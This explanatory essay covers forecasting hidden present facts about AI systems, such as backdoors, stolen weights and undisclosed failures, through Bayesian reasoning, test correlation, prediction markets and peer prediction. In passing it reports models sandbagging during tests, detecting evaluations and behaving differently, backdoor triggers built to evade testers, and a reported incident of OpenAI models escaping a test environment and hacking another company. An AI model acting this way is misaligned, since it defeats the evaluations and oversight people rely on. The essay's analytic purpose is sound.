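# Forecasting hidden present facts about AI systems

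## What makes a hidden present fact different from a future event?

Forecasting means putting a probability on a claim that the forecaster cannot yet check. People developed its methods mostly to predict future events, such as elections, prices and the weather, and they usually judge forecasters by waiting to see what happens. Some of the questions that governments, customers and AI companies now have about AI systems already have answers, but those answers may not become known with time.

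Three examples of hidden present facts are whether a model contains a backdoor, whether somebody has stolen a model's weights, and whether a laboratory has seen one of its systems fail and told no one. A backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only in response to a particular input, called the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes an auditor who receives a model and suspects that some phrase makes it misbehave, but does not know the phrase. The weights are the numbers that make up a model, and a thief who has them can run it without anything else from the company. In July 2026 OpenAI said that its AI systems had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company, as O'Brien reported in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). Before such an announcement, most outsiders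 can only guess whether anything of the sort has happened.

A hidden present fact is something already true or false that the people judging it cannot currently observe. "Present" here includes the past, so a theft from last year counts. The absence of something also counts, such as a model having no backdoor.

### Puzzles and mysteries

Intelligence agencies have drawn this distinction for decades. In Smithsonian magazine's *Risks and Riddles*, Gregory Treverton, a former vice chairman of the US National Intelligence Council, separates puzzles from mysteries. A puzzle has an answer, even if nobody at hand knows it. How many missiles the Soviet Union had, where they were and how far they could fly were all puzzles. A mystery has no definitive answer, because the outcome depends on how many factors, some of them unknown, will interact. In a 2008 report for RAND, a US research organisation,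 Treverton and Bryan Gabbard define a puzzle as a question that information available in principle would settle for good, and a mystery as one that no information could settle in advance.

By this test, backdoors, thefts and unreported failures are puzzles. According to Treverton's essay, puzzles usually go unsolved for lack of information, whereas mysteries often come with too much of it. That is why the United States spent billions on satellites to learn about Soviet warheads. The essay also describes puzzles as fairly stable, so a piece missing today is usually still worth having tomorrow. A log showing who copied a set of weights last March would be just as useful next March, provided nobody had deleted it.

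Iraq's weapons of mass destruction are somewhat hard to fit into the distinction between puzzles and mysteries. Whether Saddam Hussein had chemical or nuclear weapons looked like a clear puzzle, and US intelligence treated it as one and got it wrong. Treverton suggests that treating it as a mystery might have turned analysts away from technical details and towards Saddam's thinking. They might then have asked whether he feared his neighbours enough to boast of weapons he did not have. This is good advice, but following it doesn't seem to require calling the question a mystery, because the weapons either existed or didn't, whatever Saddam had in mind. His motives affected how reliable the evidence was, since some of it came from him and he had a reason to mislead. If Treverton's guess is right, he was hiding the fact that he had no weapons. The same caution about evidence applies wherever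 there is a concealer, meaning a person, organisation or system that gains if the fact stays hidden.

### A coin not yet tossed and a coin under a cup

Statisticians and engineers make a related distinction between aleatory uncertainty, which is chance, and epistemic uncertainty, which is missing knowledge that research can in principle supply. Both definitions appear in the US National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023). An exercise in Understanding Uncertainty's *Two faces of probability* pairs a lottery draw with a scratch card. Nobody can know next week's lottery numbers, but the scratch card's result is already printed under the foil.

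In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*, the statistician David Spiegelhalter uses a coin to show the difference between a future event and a hidden present fact. Someone asked for the probability of heads before a toss will say 50–50. If the questioner then tosses the coin, peeks at it, covers it and asks again, most people hesitate and then repeat "50–50". They are right to, because they have learned nothing about how it fell. But the only uncertainty left is their own ignorance, and the questioner, who has seen the coin, has a different probability. Spiegelhalter is therefore careful to ask for "your" probability rather than "the" probability.

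The rational probability can therefore stay at one half after a fair coin has landed, even though somebody may now know the result. In an example from the University of Dundee, one player tosses two fair coins, hides them, and truthfully tells a second player only whether both came up tails. If they did not, three equally likely results remain (heads–heads, heads–tails and tails–heads). The first coin shows heads in two of them, so the second player's probability for heads on that coin should rise from 1/2 to 2/3. No honest remark about a fair toss still to come could have that effect. When there are insiders, people whose position gives them all or much of the hidden answer, other people's statements and bets are worth studying in a way that they are not for a pure gamble.

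Someone who knows a hidden present fact may also want to keep it from others. A cheat can rig a future toss but cannot hide its result, because there isn't one yet. Once the coin is under the cup, someone who has peeked can keep quiet, lie, or offer a bet that only looks fair. Spiegelhalter sometimes uses a two-headed coin with audiences to show that even their first answer of "50–50" depended on trusting him.

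Someone may also be able to pay to look at a hidden present fact, which is impossible with a future event. Suppose a correct guess about a coin toss wins $10. A blind guess is worth $5 on average, whether it is made before the toss or after it. Once the coin has landed under a cup, a player who can lift the cup before guessing is sure of the $10, so the look is worth up to $5. The National Academies' study notes that when missing knowledge makes a decision hard, it can be worth gathering more before deciding, if time and cost allow. Suppose, with invented figures, that a buyer puts the chance of a backdoor in an AI model at 2%, the cost of deploying a backdoored model at $100 million and the cost of going without the model at $5 million. Deploying without an inspection has an expected loss of $2 million, which is less than $5 million, so the buyer deploys. A perfect inspection would reduce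 the expected loss to $100,000, from the 2% chance of having to go without the model, so the inspection is worth up to $1.9 million. Real inspections are sometimes wrong, so they are worth less.

Research can therefore help a forecaster more with a hidden fact than with a chance event. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) reproduces vetting instructions that use "Will this coin come up heads?" as an example of a bad question, because a forecaster can do little except give the base rate, which is how often such events happen in general. That objection doesn't apply if the coin has already landed under a cup and the forecaster can lift the cup. Fox and Ulkumen (2011) illustrate the difference in *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty*. Someone confident that France is slightly larger than Spain should give that a probability of 1, but someone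 equally confident that Norway's football team is slightly stronger than Sweden's might give Norway only a 0.6 chance of winning a particular match.

Finally, a hidden present fact may come out at any time or never. Everyone sees how a coin lands once it is tossed, but a coin that is already lying under a cover may stay covered for a minute or for good. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is about ways to reward honest opinions when the truth may never emerge. It includes the case of a crime already committed, where a person who was not at the scene has to rely on eyewitnesses.

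Which kind of uncertainty one faces depends partly on one's access. For Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it, with more data or a better model, and aleatory if the modeller sees none. By that rule an auditor reading a company's logs has epistemic uncertainty about a theft, while a member of the public with no prospect of ever finding out could file the same theft under chance. That does no harm to the arithmetic. It becomes a mistake once the outsider forgets that somebody else may know. (People do not in practice treat the two coins alike: Fox and Ulkumen cite a study whose participants preferred guessing a die before the roll to guessing it afterwards.)

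### Degrees of concealment

Facts are often hidden because nobody has looked for them. A company may never have read the access records that would reveal a theft, or a model may fail on a kind of input that no tester has tried. In such cases, no insider knows the answer or is lying about it, and a competent search has a fair chance of finding it.

In other cases a few people know the fact and keep quiet. For example, engineers see a system fail, but their employer publishes nothing, perhaps on legal advice or from embarrassment. The records may be accurate but hard to get. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely lets an outsider tell whether a company has softened or withheld negative findings.

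Active hiding is harder to deal with because the evidence itself becomes suspect. Someone who plants a backdoor can pick a trigger that testers are unlikely to type, and a thief can erase traces. A model may also deliberately perform below its ability during a test, which Brundage and colleagues expect to become more likely as systems grow more capable. They propose four levels of assurance for audits, from the lowest, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, to the highest, where auditors can rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026 they judged the upper two levels not yet feasible and placed the best current practice at the lowest, which meant auditors were more likely to catch a company's mistakes than deliberate deception.

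The way a fact is hidden can change. An unnoticed failure becomes a secret when an engineer finds it in the logs and tells only a manager, and it becomes a concealment if the manager has the logs wiped. Even a fact that someone is actively hiding can sometimes be found in public records. According to Treverton's essay, a year before the scandal at Enron, the US energy company whose former chief executive later went to prison for fraud, several financial analysts worked out from its published statements that its actual cash flow was virtually nil.

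### Questions that are partly about the future

Many questions people ask combine a present fact with a future event. Before the 2011 raid on a compound in Pakistan, Barack Obama did not know whether Osama bin Laden was there (he later called it "a 55/45 situation") or whether the operation would work. Fox and Ulkumen treat the first doubt as mainly epistemic and the second as mainly aleatory. If the raid had, say, an 80% chance of working with bin Laden present, the chance of finding him there and succeeding was 0.55 × 0.8, or 44%. Better intelligence could have moved the 55% a long way in either direction, but it could have helped much less in predicting a mechanical fault on the night.

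"Was it stolen, and will that come out?" has the same structure:

P(stolen and revealed) = P(stolen) × P(revealed, given stolen)

A question that asks whether a fact will become public by a certain date is a disclosure question, and its answer is not the probability that the fact is true. One forecaster might think a theft 30% likely and give a real theft a 20% chance of becoming public within the year, while another thinks a theft 10% likely and gives it a 60% chance of becoming public. Both would answer 6% to the disclosure question, although the first thinks a theft is three times as likely. In *Information Markets, Decision Markets, Attention Markets, Action Markets* (2022), the essayist Scott Alexander described this problem in a forecasting question that asked whether two public health agencies would claim that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. He argued that the forecast would probably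 change if the question required one agency, or five, or set a deadline of 2030, although none of those changes affects where the virus came from.

### Forecasts, scores, markets, panels and audits

A forecast is basically a probability, and the reason to state it as a number is that words lose information. In 1961 the US military gave the planned invasion of Cuba a 30% chance of success. According to Spiegelhalter, this became "a fair chance" in the report that reached President Kennedy. The invasion went ahead and failed.

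Numerical forecasts can also be scored. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for true and 0 for false, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to a backdoor, 70% to a theft and 40% to an unreported failure, and the theft and the failure were real but there was no backdoor. The squared gaps are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.36, and their average is 0.153. Answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.25. A forecaster who believes a claim with probability *q* but reports *p* should expect a score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). This is lowest when *p* equals *q*, so forecasters can expect their best score when they report what they believe. The second term, *q*(1 − *q*), comes from the forecaster's own uncertainty, and only more knowledge will shrink it. A forecast about a hidden fact can be scored only if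 the fact is revealed.

A good score depends on both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the rate at which claims prove true, so about one in five of the claims a calibrated forecaster puts at 20% is true. Discrimination, also called "resolution" in the forecasting literature, is how well the probabilities separate true claims from false ones. If five of 100 models have backdoors, a forecaster who says 5% for every model is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, and doesn't help anyone decide which model to inspect. This forecaster's Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.0475. A colleague says 40% for ten models, four of which have backdoors, and 1% for the other ninety, one of which does. The colleague is about as well calibrated and far more useful, and scores 0.034. The difference in scores looks small given the difference in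 usefulness, which tends to happen when the fact in question is rare.

A prediction market gets its probability from trading. It offers contracts that pay, say, $1 if a claim is judged true at settlement, when the question is decided. A trader who thinks the claim 50% likely and sees a price of 30 cents expects to gain 20 cents on each contract, and buying pushes the price up, so the price can serve as a rough probability. The claim does not have to be about the future, although an essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance* (2024) describes such a market as a way to learn "a specific fact that will take place in the future". Alexander describes a market on whether a musician's recent death was drug-related. It could work because traders expected an autopsy or an investigation to settle the question.

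Expert panels ask selected people for their probabilities and combine or compare the answers. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which features in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers. One round asked them to forecast how AI will affect AI research and the companies that do it. Panellists may know more about the field than the public does, but nobody has seen the answer to a question like that. If the same people were asked about a hidden present fact, one of them might already know the answer.

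An auditor directly examines the model, the records or the organisation, while markets and panels rely on what their members already know or can find out. For the most advanced AI companies, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep, secure access to non-public information, including model internals, training processes, governance records and interviews with staff. The company being audited controls nearly all of that information.

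## How much should a clean test or a long silence change your mind?

Finding nothing is some evidence that there is nothing to find. The less often the search would miss a real problem, the stronger that evidence is. Bayes' rule combines this miss rate with how likely the problem seemed before the search to give the probability that the problem still exists. The arithmetic is the same for a scan of a model, a sonar search of the seabed or three years without a news story.

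### One test

The calculation uses three numbers. The prior, *p*, is how probable someone thinks a claim is before seeing a particular piece of evidence. The sensitivity, *s*, is the chance that a test reports a problem when there is one. The false-positive rate, *f*, is the chance that it reports a problem when there is none.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of models have some serious flaw, and that a test has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Out of 10,000 models, 500 have the flaw. The test catches 400 of these and misses 100. It also raises 475 false alarms among the 9,500 sound models and passes the other 9,025. So 9,125 models pass, 100 of them flawed, and a clean result leaves a 1.1% chance of a flaw. An alarm raises the chance to 46%, because 400 of the 875 alarms are real. In symbols:

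P(flaw, given a clean result) = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

P(flaw, given an alarm) = *ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

It is often quicker to work in odds. A 5% prior is odds of 1 to 19. An alarm multiplies the odds by *s*/*f*, which is 16 here, and a clean result multiplies them by (1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*), or about 0.21. Statisticians call these multipliers likelihood ratios. They stay the same whatever the prior, but the final probability does not:

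| Prior | After an alarm | After a clean test | After two independent clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| 5% | 46% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 80% | 5% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 94% | 17% | 4% |

In *Interpreting a covid-19 test result*, Watson, Whiting and Brush describe a London family doctor with a cough and a fever whose swab comes back negative. They assume the test has a sensitivity of 70% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The doctor's symptoms, job and city had already made covid-19 about 90% likely. The negative swab lowers that probability to 74%, and a second independent negative would lower it to 47%. They still advise the doctor to stay at home.

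A clean result from a highly sensitive test is still weak evidence of safety if the test also flags most acceptable models. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two imaginary red-teaming campaigns (organised attempts to make a model misbehave). Both succeed against 90% of unsafe models. One succeeds against only 10% of acceptable models, so if it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. The other succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, so its failure reduces the odds by only a third. To measure sensitivity, a laboratory needs a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their procedure caught them, and outsiders need that figure to weigh a clean result.

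### A second test

A second clean test may provide as much evidence as the first or none, depending on whether the two tests make the same mistakes. If their errors are independent, the second test misses 20 of the 100 flawed models that passed the first and passes about 8,574 of the sound ones, so the chance of a flaw drops from 1.1% to 0.2%. If the second test makes the same mistakes as the first, it passes the same 9,125 models, and the chance stays at 1.1% no matter how many times anyone repeats the test.

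Most pairs of tests fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study AI models that judge whether statements are true, and ask how often two of them accept the same false one. Their formula works for any two tests. With miss rates *a* and *b*, and a correlation *ρ* between the misses:

P(both miss) = *ab* + *ρ*√[*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)]

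In the invented case, each test misses 20% of flawed models. If the tests' misses have a correlation of 0.3, the share of flawed models that pass both tests is 8.8% instead of 4%, or 44 models instead of 20. If false alarms are still independent, a model that passes both tests has about a 0.5% chance of being flawed, more than twice the chance if misses were also independent.

Choosing a checker from a different developer did very little to reduce this overlap among the 15 models that Gorbett and colleagues tested. With one way of reading the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another, that share rose slightly. Each checker's accuracy mattered more. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate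 models have more strongly correlated errors.

In medical testing, when two tests tend to err on the same people, the second is less sensitive among those the first called negative, as *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains. *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* therefore recommends using a different kind of test rather than repeating the same one.

Tests of a single AI model often share a blind spot that comes from the model itself. If a backdoor needs an odd trigger phrase, ten sets of ordinary prompts will all miss it. A model may also notice that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The evidence is mixed on whether noticing a test changes what a model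 does. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, 24% of hazardous tasks ended unsafely when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's reasoning showed that it suspected a test, against 39% otherwise. But in another episode, a model guessed that it was in a simulation and carried out a hazardous pour anyway. Kaur argues that if a model follows a single policy of behaving well whenever it suspects a test, all the tests together can reveal no more than that policy allows.

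The search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed in the Atlantic in June 2009, shows how a shared failure can weaken the evidence from silence. The aircraft had two flight recorders, each with an underwater sound beacon. Ships listened for 31 days and heard nothing. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, put the chance of a beacon surviving the crash at 80% and the chance of hearing a working beacon within range at 90%. If the beacons survived or failed independently, the ships had a 92% chance of hearing at least one. If the beacons always survived or failed together, the chance was 72%. The team leaned towards the second case and used 77%.

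In fact the wreck lay in an area the ships had covered thoroughly. One recovered beacon gave no signal even with a full battery, and both had probably failed in the crash. The team had doubted the beacons enough to draw a second map assuming neither worked, and the wreck lay in a high-probability part of that map. The team later thought it would have been better to treat the location and the state of the beacons as two unknowns in one calculation. An auditor can do the same by assigning an explicit probability to the possibility that a test does not work on a given kind of flaw.

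### Silence

Silence is like a weak test that repeats itself every month or year. If a true fact has a chance *r* of coming out in any one year, and a false one cannot come out, then after *n* silent years:

P(true, given silence) = *p*(1 − *r*)ⁿ / [*p*(1 − *r*)ⁿ + 1 − *p*]

If you start with a 20% probability that a model's weights were stolen, and real thefts have a 10% chance of becoming public each year, three years of silence reduce that probability only to about 15%. If the yearly chance is 50%, three silent years reduce it to 3%. At the 10% rate, reaching 3% would take almost 20 years.

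But *r* is usually a guess. If 10% and 50% seem equally likely, a 20% prior should fall to nearly 10% after three years of silence. Putting the average, 30%, into the formula gives about 8%, which is too low because a theft that has stayed secret for three years was probably one of the hard ones to expose. And if one real theft in ten would never come out, a 20% prior can't fall below 2.4%, however long the silence lasts. Stone and colleagues made a similar allowance. Aircraft had taken almost six days to find any floating debris, which seemed so unlikely that the team assumed a 70% chance that the search had been ineffective for most of that time, for unknown reasons.

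Health officials rely on silence when they decide whether a disease has gone. Only about one infection in 200 with wild poliovirus type 1 causes paralysis, so the virus can spread unseen. Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, estimated that Nigeria's surveillance, which combined reports of paralysis with sewage samples, had a 5–9% chance of detecting the virus in any month if it was still circulating. Starting from even odds that the virus had gone, they put the probability that Nigeria was free of it at 85% after 23 months without a detection. (A flat 7% a month in the formula above gives 84%.) In July 2016 the virus was detected again in the north-eastern state of Borno. By August 2020, nobody had detected it in Nigeria since 2016, and the estimated probability that it had gone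 was 98%.

An 85% forecast should be wrong about one time in seven, so the return of polio does not discredit the model. But the model is only a modest success, because Nightingale and colleagues did the calculation afterwards, and with a less strict definition of "circulating" the model would have given a high probability by mid-2015 that the virus had gone.

The virus survived in Borno, a state that had gone longer without a reported case than Kano, where Nigeria's most recent case had occurred. *A spatial model of Wild Poliovirus Type 1 in Kano State, Nigeria* (McCarthy, Chabot-Couture and Shuaib, 2016) gave a 91% probability that the virus was gone from Kano as of October 2015. But Borno had an insurgency, and its silence was longer partly because fewer people could look for cases there. *Continued Endemic Wild Poliovirus Transmission in Security-Compromised Areas* (Nnadi, Damisa and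 colleagues, 2017) reports that genetic differences between the viruses found in Borno pointed to a long period of undetected spread. Nightingale and colleagues warn that inaccessible areas can weaken both kinds of surveillance at once. An AI laboratory with something to hide can deliberately create a similar silence by limiting what outsiders can inspect.

### When finding nothing means little

Absence of evidence is strong evidence against a claim if the claim, were it true, would almost certainly have left a trace that somebody would have seen. Suppose a company's access log would record 99% of thefts and nobody could have altered it. A clean log would then reduce a 5% suspicion of theft to about 0.05%. If the thief could edit the log, a clean log would be very weak evidence that no theft occurred.

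Kaur calculates this for a test of 520 prompts that produces no harmful answers. A model that gives harmful answers to 1% of such prompts would pass all 520 only 0.5% of the time, so a clean result is good evidence against a rate that high. A model that gives one harmful answer per 10,000 prompts would pass 95% of the time. At 95% confidence, we can conclude only that the rate is below 0.57%. A service that answers a million similar prompts a day could stay under that limit and still give more than 5,000 harmful answers daily.

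Even this assumes that the prompts are independent. Test writers often produce many variants of one template, and a model tends to respond to them similarly. If the prompts come in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each, then by Kaur's correction 520 prompts give about as much information as 153 independent ones. A clean record on one kind of prompt also doesn't limit what the model might do on another kind, so more prompts may add nothing to a search for a backdoor if none contain the right trigger.

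### What a look is worth

The earlier example of a buyer checking an AI model for a backdoor assumed a perfect inspection, but the same method works for an imperfect one, such as the test with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate. The prior chance of a flaw here is 5%. If deploying a flawed model causes a loss of 100 and withholding any model, flawed or sound, causes a loss of 10, deployment is the better choice whenever the chance of a flaw is below 10%.

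Without a test, the company deploys the model and expects to lose 5. With a test, it deploys after a clean result and withholds the model after an alarm. It then deploys a flawed model 1% of the time, at an expected cost of 1, and withholds the model 8.75% of the time, at an expected cost of 0.875. Its total expected loss is about 1.9, so the test is worth up to about 3.1. A perfect test would be worth 4.5.

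After one clean result, a second independent test adds only about 0.3, and a test that repeats all the first one's mistakes adds nothing.

A test is also useless when no result could change the decision. With a prior of 0.5%, even an alarm would raise the chance of a flaw only to about 7%, and the company would deploy anyway. With a prior of 40%, it would withhold the model even after a clean result. At these costs, this test is useful only for priors between about 0.7% and 35%. Similarly, a forecasting panel that moves the estimate from 5% to 12% helps the company decide whether to deploy, but one that moves it only to 8% does not, however well calibrated its members are.

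### Where the prior comes from

The usual source of a prior is a base rate, such as the share of similar companies that have had the same problem. For hidden facts the records hold only the cases that came out. The correction is simple if someone knows how often true cases come out:

true rate = discovered rate / share of true cases that come out

The share is hard to measure because undiscovered cases can't be counted directly. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates it for American companies using the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal. Andersen had audited roughly a fifth of large listed companies. These companies had to hire new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for old problems, as did journalists and investors. The paper compares how often frauds that began before the collapse came to light at these companies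 and at others. It concludes that in normal times only about a third of frauds come to light, and that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

"Fraud" here means allegations that companies settled before a verdict. The estimate depends on Andersen's clients having been no more dishonest than other auditors' clients, which earlier comparisons support. If the extra scrutiny still missed some frauds, the share that normally comes out is lower than a third.

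The rate of discovered incidents is too low to use as a prior, and lowering it further because a company has no known incident makes the error worse. Suppose 3% of companies have had a known incident and a third of incidents come out, so the true rate is 9%. For a company with no known incident, the probability should fall from 9% to about 6%. Starting from 3% and then allowing for the silence gives 2%, a third of the correct figure, because the 3% already excludes every incident that stayed hidden.

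The one-third figure comes from American companies around 2000, and there is little reason to expect the same share of weight thefts or unreported AI failures to be discovered. Some kinds of incident may have no discovered cases, so dividing by the share discovered would give an estimate of zero. Such a record can still set an upper limit. If 300 company-years have passed without a known incident, the discovered rate is probably below 1% a year (at 95% confidence). The true rate could then be as high as 3% a year if a third of incidents are discovered, or 30% if only one in 30 is.

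## How can a question be settled and scored if the answer may never come out?

Forecasting platforms score or pay people when a question is settled, but the evidence needed to settle a question about a hidden present fact may never come out. Most platforms avoid this problem by asking disclosure questions, which have an answer by a fixed date even if the fact stays hidden.

### Questions about announcements

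False reports aside, the price of a disclosure question estimates the product given earlier, P(true) × P(revealed in time, given true).

Manifold is a prediction-market site that uses play money. Its market *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of...* settles as "yes" if Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses before 2027 a cyberattack in which it believes thieves took the weights of at least one of its proprietary models. The attack must have taken place after the market opened. On 9 May 2026 the price was 41%.

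Suppose there is at most one theft to announce, and at most an even chance that the lab would announce it in time. A price of 41% then implies at least an 82% chance of theft, because 0.41/0.5 = 0.82. If only a third of thefts came out, like the American corporate frauds discussed earlier, the implied chance would be 123%, which is impossible. (Several thefts would mean several chances of an announcement. In that case 0.82 is the minimum expected number of thefts, and the chance of at least one can be lower.)

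Anyone who accepts the price as the probability of "yes" must therefore believe that a theft is very likely, or that labs announce most thefts. Two traders, whose trades carry a robot symbol, put that probability much lower, at 18% and about 25%. The second argued that companies have every reason to play down a breach or keep quiet about it. If a theft has an even chance of being announced, their estimates imply chances of theft of 36% and about 50%.

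The market was too small for such disagreements to mean much. Its pool held about 1,000 units of play money, the amount Manifold offers a new user, and its 36 traders had traded a total of about 1,800 units. A single bet of 78 units against the claim moved the price from 43.3% to 39.6%. Someone who thought the right price was 18% could win only a little play money by betting, and might have to wait until the end of the year to receive it. The 41% price is therefore weak evidence about announcements, and even weaker evidence about thefts.

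These questions often have few forecasters. AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes how OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Metaculus, a site where people submit probabilities and earn scores for them, has a question on whether anyone will confirm that these models also took OpenAI weights (*Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July...*). In September 2026 the question had 14 forecasters and stood at 7%.

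Detailed rules make settlement more predictable, but they can also help someone who wants to hide the answer. Manifold's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights from a...* lists the governments, security firms and kinds of news report that can establish a theft. A denial by the victim "weighs heavily" against a "yes", so a company that wants to hide a theft can make a "no" more likely by denying it. In December 2025 the market had three traders and a price of 50%, which may just be its starting price.

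Questions about public leaks are easier to settle because anyone can check. Manifold's *When will the weights for Apple's on-device LLM be leaked?* requires weights that people can download, and a researcher's demonstration of a leak doesn't count. Manifold's *Will AlphaFold 3 weights be leaked by 2025-01-31?*, about Google DeepMind's protein-prediction model, accepts files that reproduce the model's known results. In Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022), 57 forecasters gave a leak or hack of Meta's OPT-175B a median probability of 1%, and the question settled as "no". That result is good evidence that nobody published the weights, but the question would also have settled as "no" if someone had stolen them and kept the copy private.

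Asking about the theft itself doesn't help much. A question hosted in Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* asks whether the weights of any frontier lab's system will be "stolen or leaked" before 2030, with no mention of an announcement. Whoever settles it will still know only about the thefts that have become public.

If organisers treat silence as "no", they reward forecasters for predicting what will become public rather than what is true. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that a lab's weights have been stolen, but thinks a theft would have only a 5% chance of coming out by the deadline. The question then has a 4.5% chance of settling as "yes". The forecaster's honest answer of 90% has an expected Brier score of 0.77, where lower is better, while an answer of 4.5% has an expected score of 0.04. A colleague who thinks a theft is 4.5% likely and certain to come out would give the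 same 4.5% answer and expect the same score. Over many such questions, both would look well calibrated, and nobody could tell from their scores which of them was right about thefts.

A lab can also lower the price by silencing its staff, without making its weights any safer. In principle, a reader can correct for secrecy by dividing the price by the chance that a real theft would become public. But if that chance could be anywhere from 10% to 40%, a price of 4% could mean a theft probability as high as 40% or as low as 10%.

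### Paying people to predict one another

Other methods compare participants' reports with each other instead of with the outcome. Suppose two auditors each run the test from the previous section (80% sensitivity, 5% false positives) on the same model, with independent errors. The prior chance of a flaw is again 5%, but nobody will ever learn whether the model has it. The simplest scheme pays the auditors when their reports match. But when one auditor gets an alarm, there is still a 61% chance that the other gets a clean result, so the first does better by reporting a clean result too. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* describes such schemes as "disguised guessing games" in which people try to guess the majority opinion.

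Peer prediction deals with this by scoring each auditor's report as a forecast of the other auditor's report. If an auditor reports an alarm, the organiser records a 39% forecast that the other will report one too. If the auditor reports a clean result, the forecast is 6%. If an auditor did get an alarm, there is a 39% chance that the other did too, so reporting it gives the better expected score, as long as the other auditor is honest.

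*Theorist Toolbox* (2026) traces the method to a 2005 paper by Miller and colleagues and notes that the method works only if the two people's evidence is related. If one auditor's result gave no information about the other's, the organiser would record the same forecast whatever the first auditor reported, and that auditor would gain nothing by reporting honestly.

A further weakness is that honesty is only one of several equilibria, meaning sets of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own strategy. In the example, two honest auditors have an expected Brier score of 0.071. If both always report a clean result, their score is 0.003, which is better. The auditors would therefore do best by agreeing never to raise an alarm, which would help anyone concealing a problem.

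The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, asks people for their own answer and for a guess at how many others will give each answer. It pays most for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Suppose 20% of a lab's staff report having seen a failure that the lab never disclosed, and the average guess was 10%. Each "yes" then earns ln(20/10), or 0.69, and each "no" earns ln(80/90), or −0.12, with a separate payment for accurate guesses. The reasoning is that someone who has seen a failure has grounds to think that others have too, and so should expect "yes" to be more common than the group as a whole predicts. (The "surprisingly popular" method, covered later, uses the same comparison to pick the answer most likely to be true.)

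There is little evidence that these methods work on real people. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* reviews more than 25 of them and doesn't yet recommend using them, mainly because few studies have tested them and participants struggle to understand how they are paid. Some of the better results come from simple versions. In an experiment by Karger and colleagues, 1,284 people recruited online worked on ten forecasting tasks. Those who expected to earn most by matching the predictions of "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts, were significantly more accurate than those with no incentive. This is encouraging, but the participants had good reason to think the superforecasters were close to the truth, while a company's critics and defenders may have no comparison group they both trust.

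Theorists have also been relaxing the assumptions behind peer prediction. Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, note that the usual proofs assume people value payments linearly, so that a certain $50 is as good as an even chance of $100. For yes-or-no evidence, they design a scheme in which anyone who prefers more money to less does best by being honest. Yu (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, offers a similar guarantee for rankings, which might suit auditors who find it easier to rank models by suspicion than to give probabilities. Yu tested the method on simulated data and a dataset of people's sushi preferences. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to language models, shows that honesty can remain nearly optimal when the judges have different priors, if there are enough participants and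 judges.

### A market that settles itself

*Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams, 2018) considers markets for cases where nobody can wait for an outcome, such as events in the distant future. The simplest kind pays traders according to the market's own closing price. Manifold's guidance, *Self-resolving*, advises against this because traders need only guess what other traders will do, and nothing connects the price to the question.

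Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, have a more careful design. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and give their own probability once. After each forecast the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last few traders get a flat fee, and everyone else gets a payment that depends on the final forecast. If the previous forecast was *m*, the trader's own was *x* and the final one is *z*, then:

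payment = *z* ln(*x*/*m*) + (1 − *z*) ln[(1 − *x*)/(1 − *m*)]

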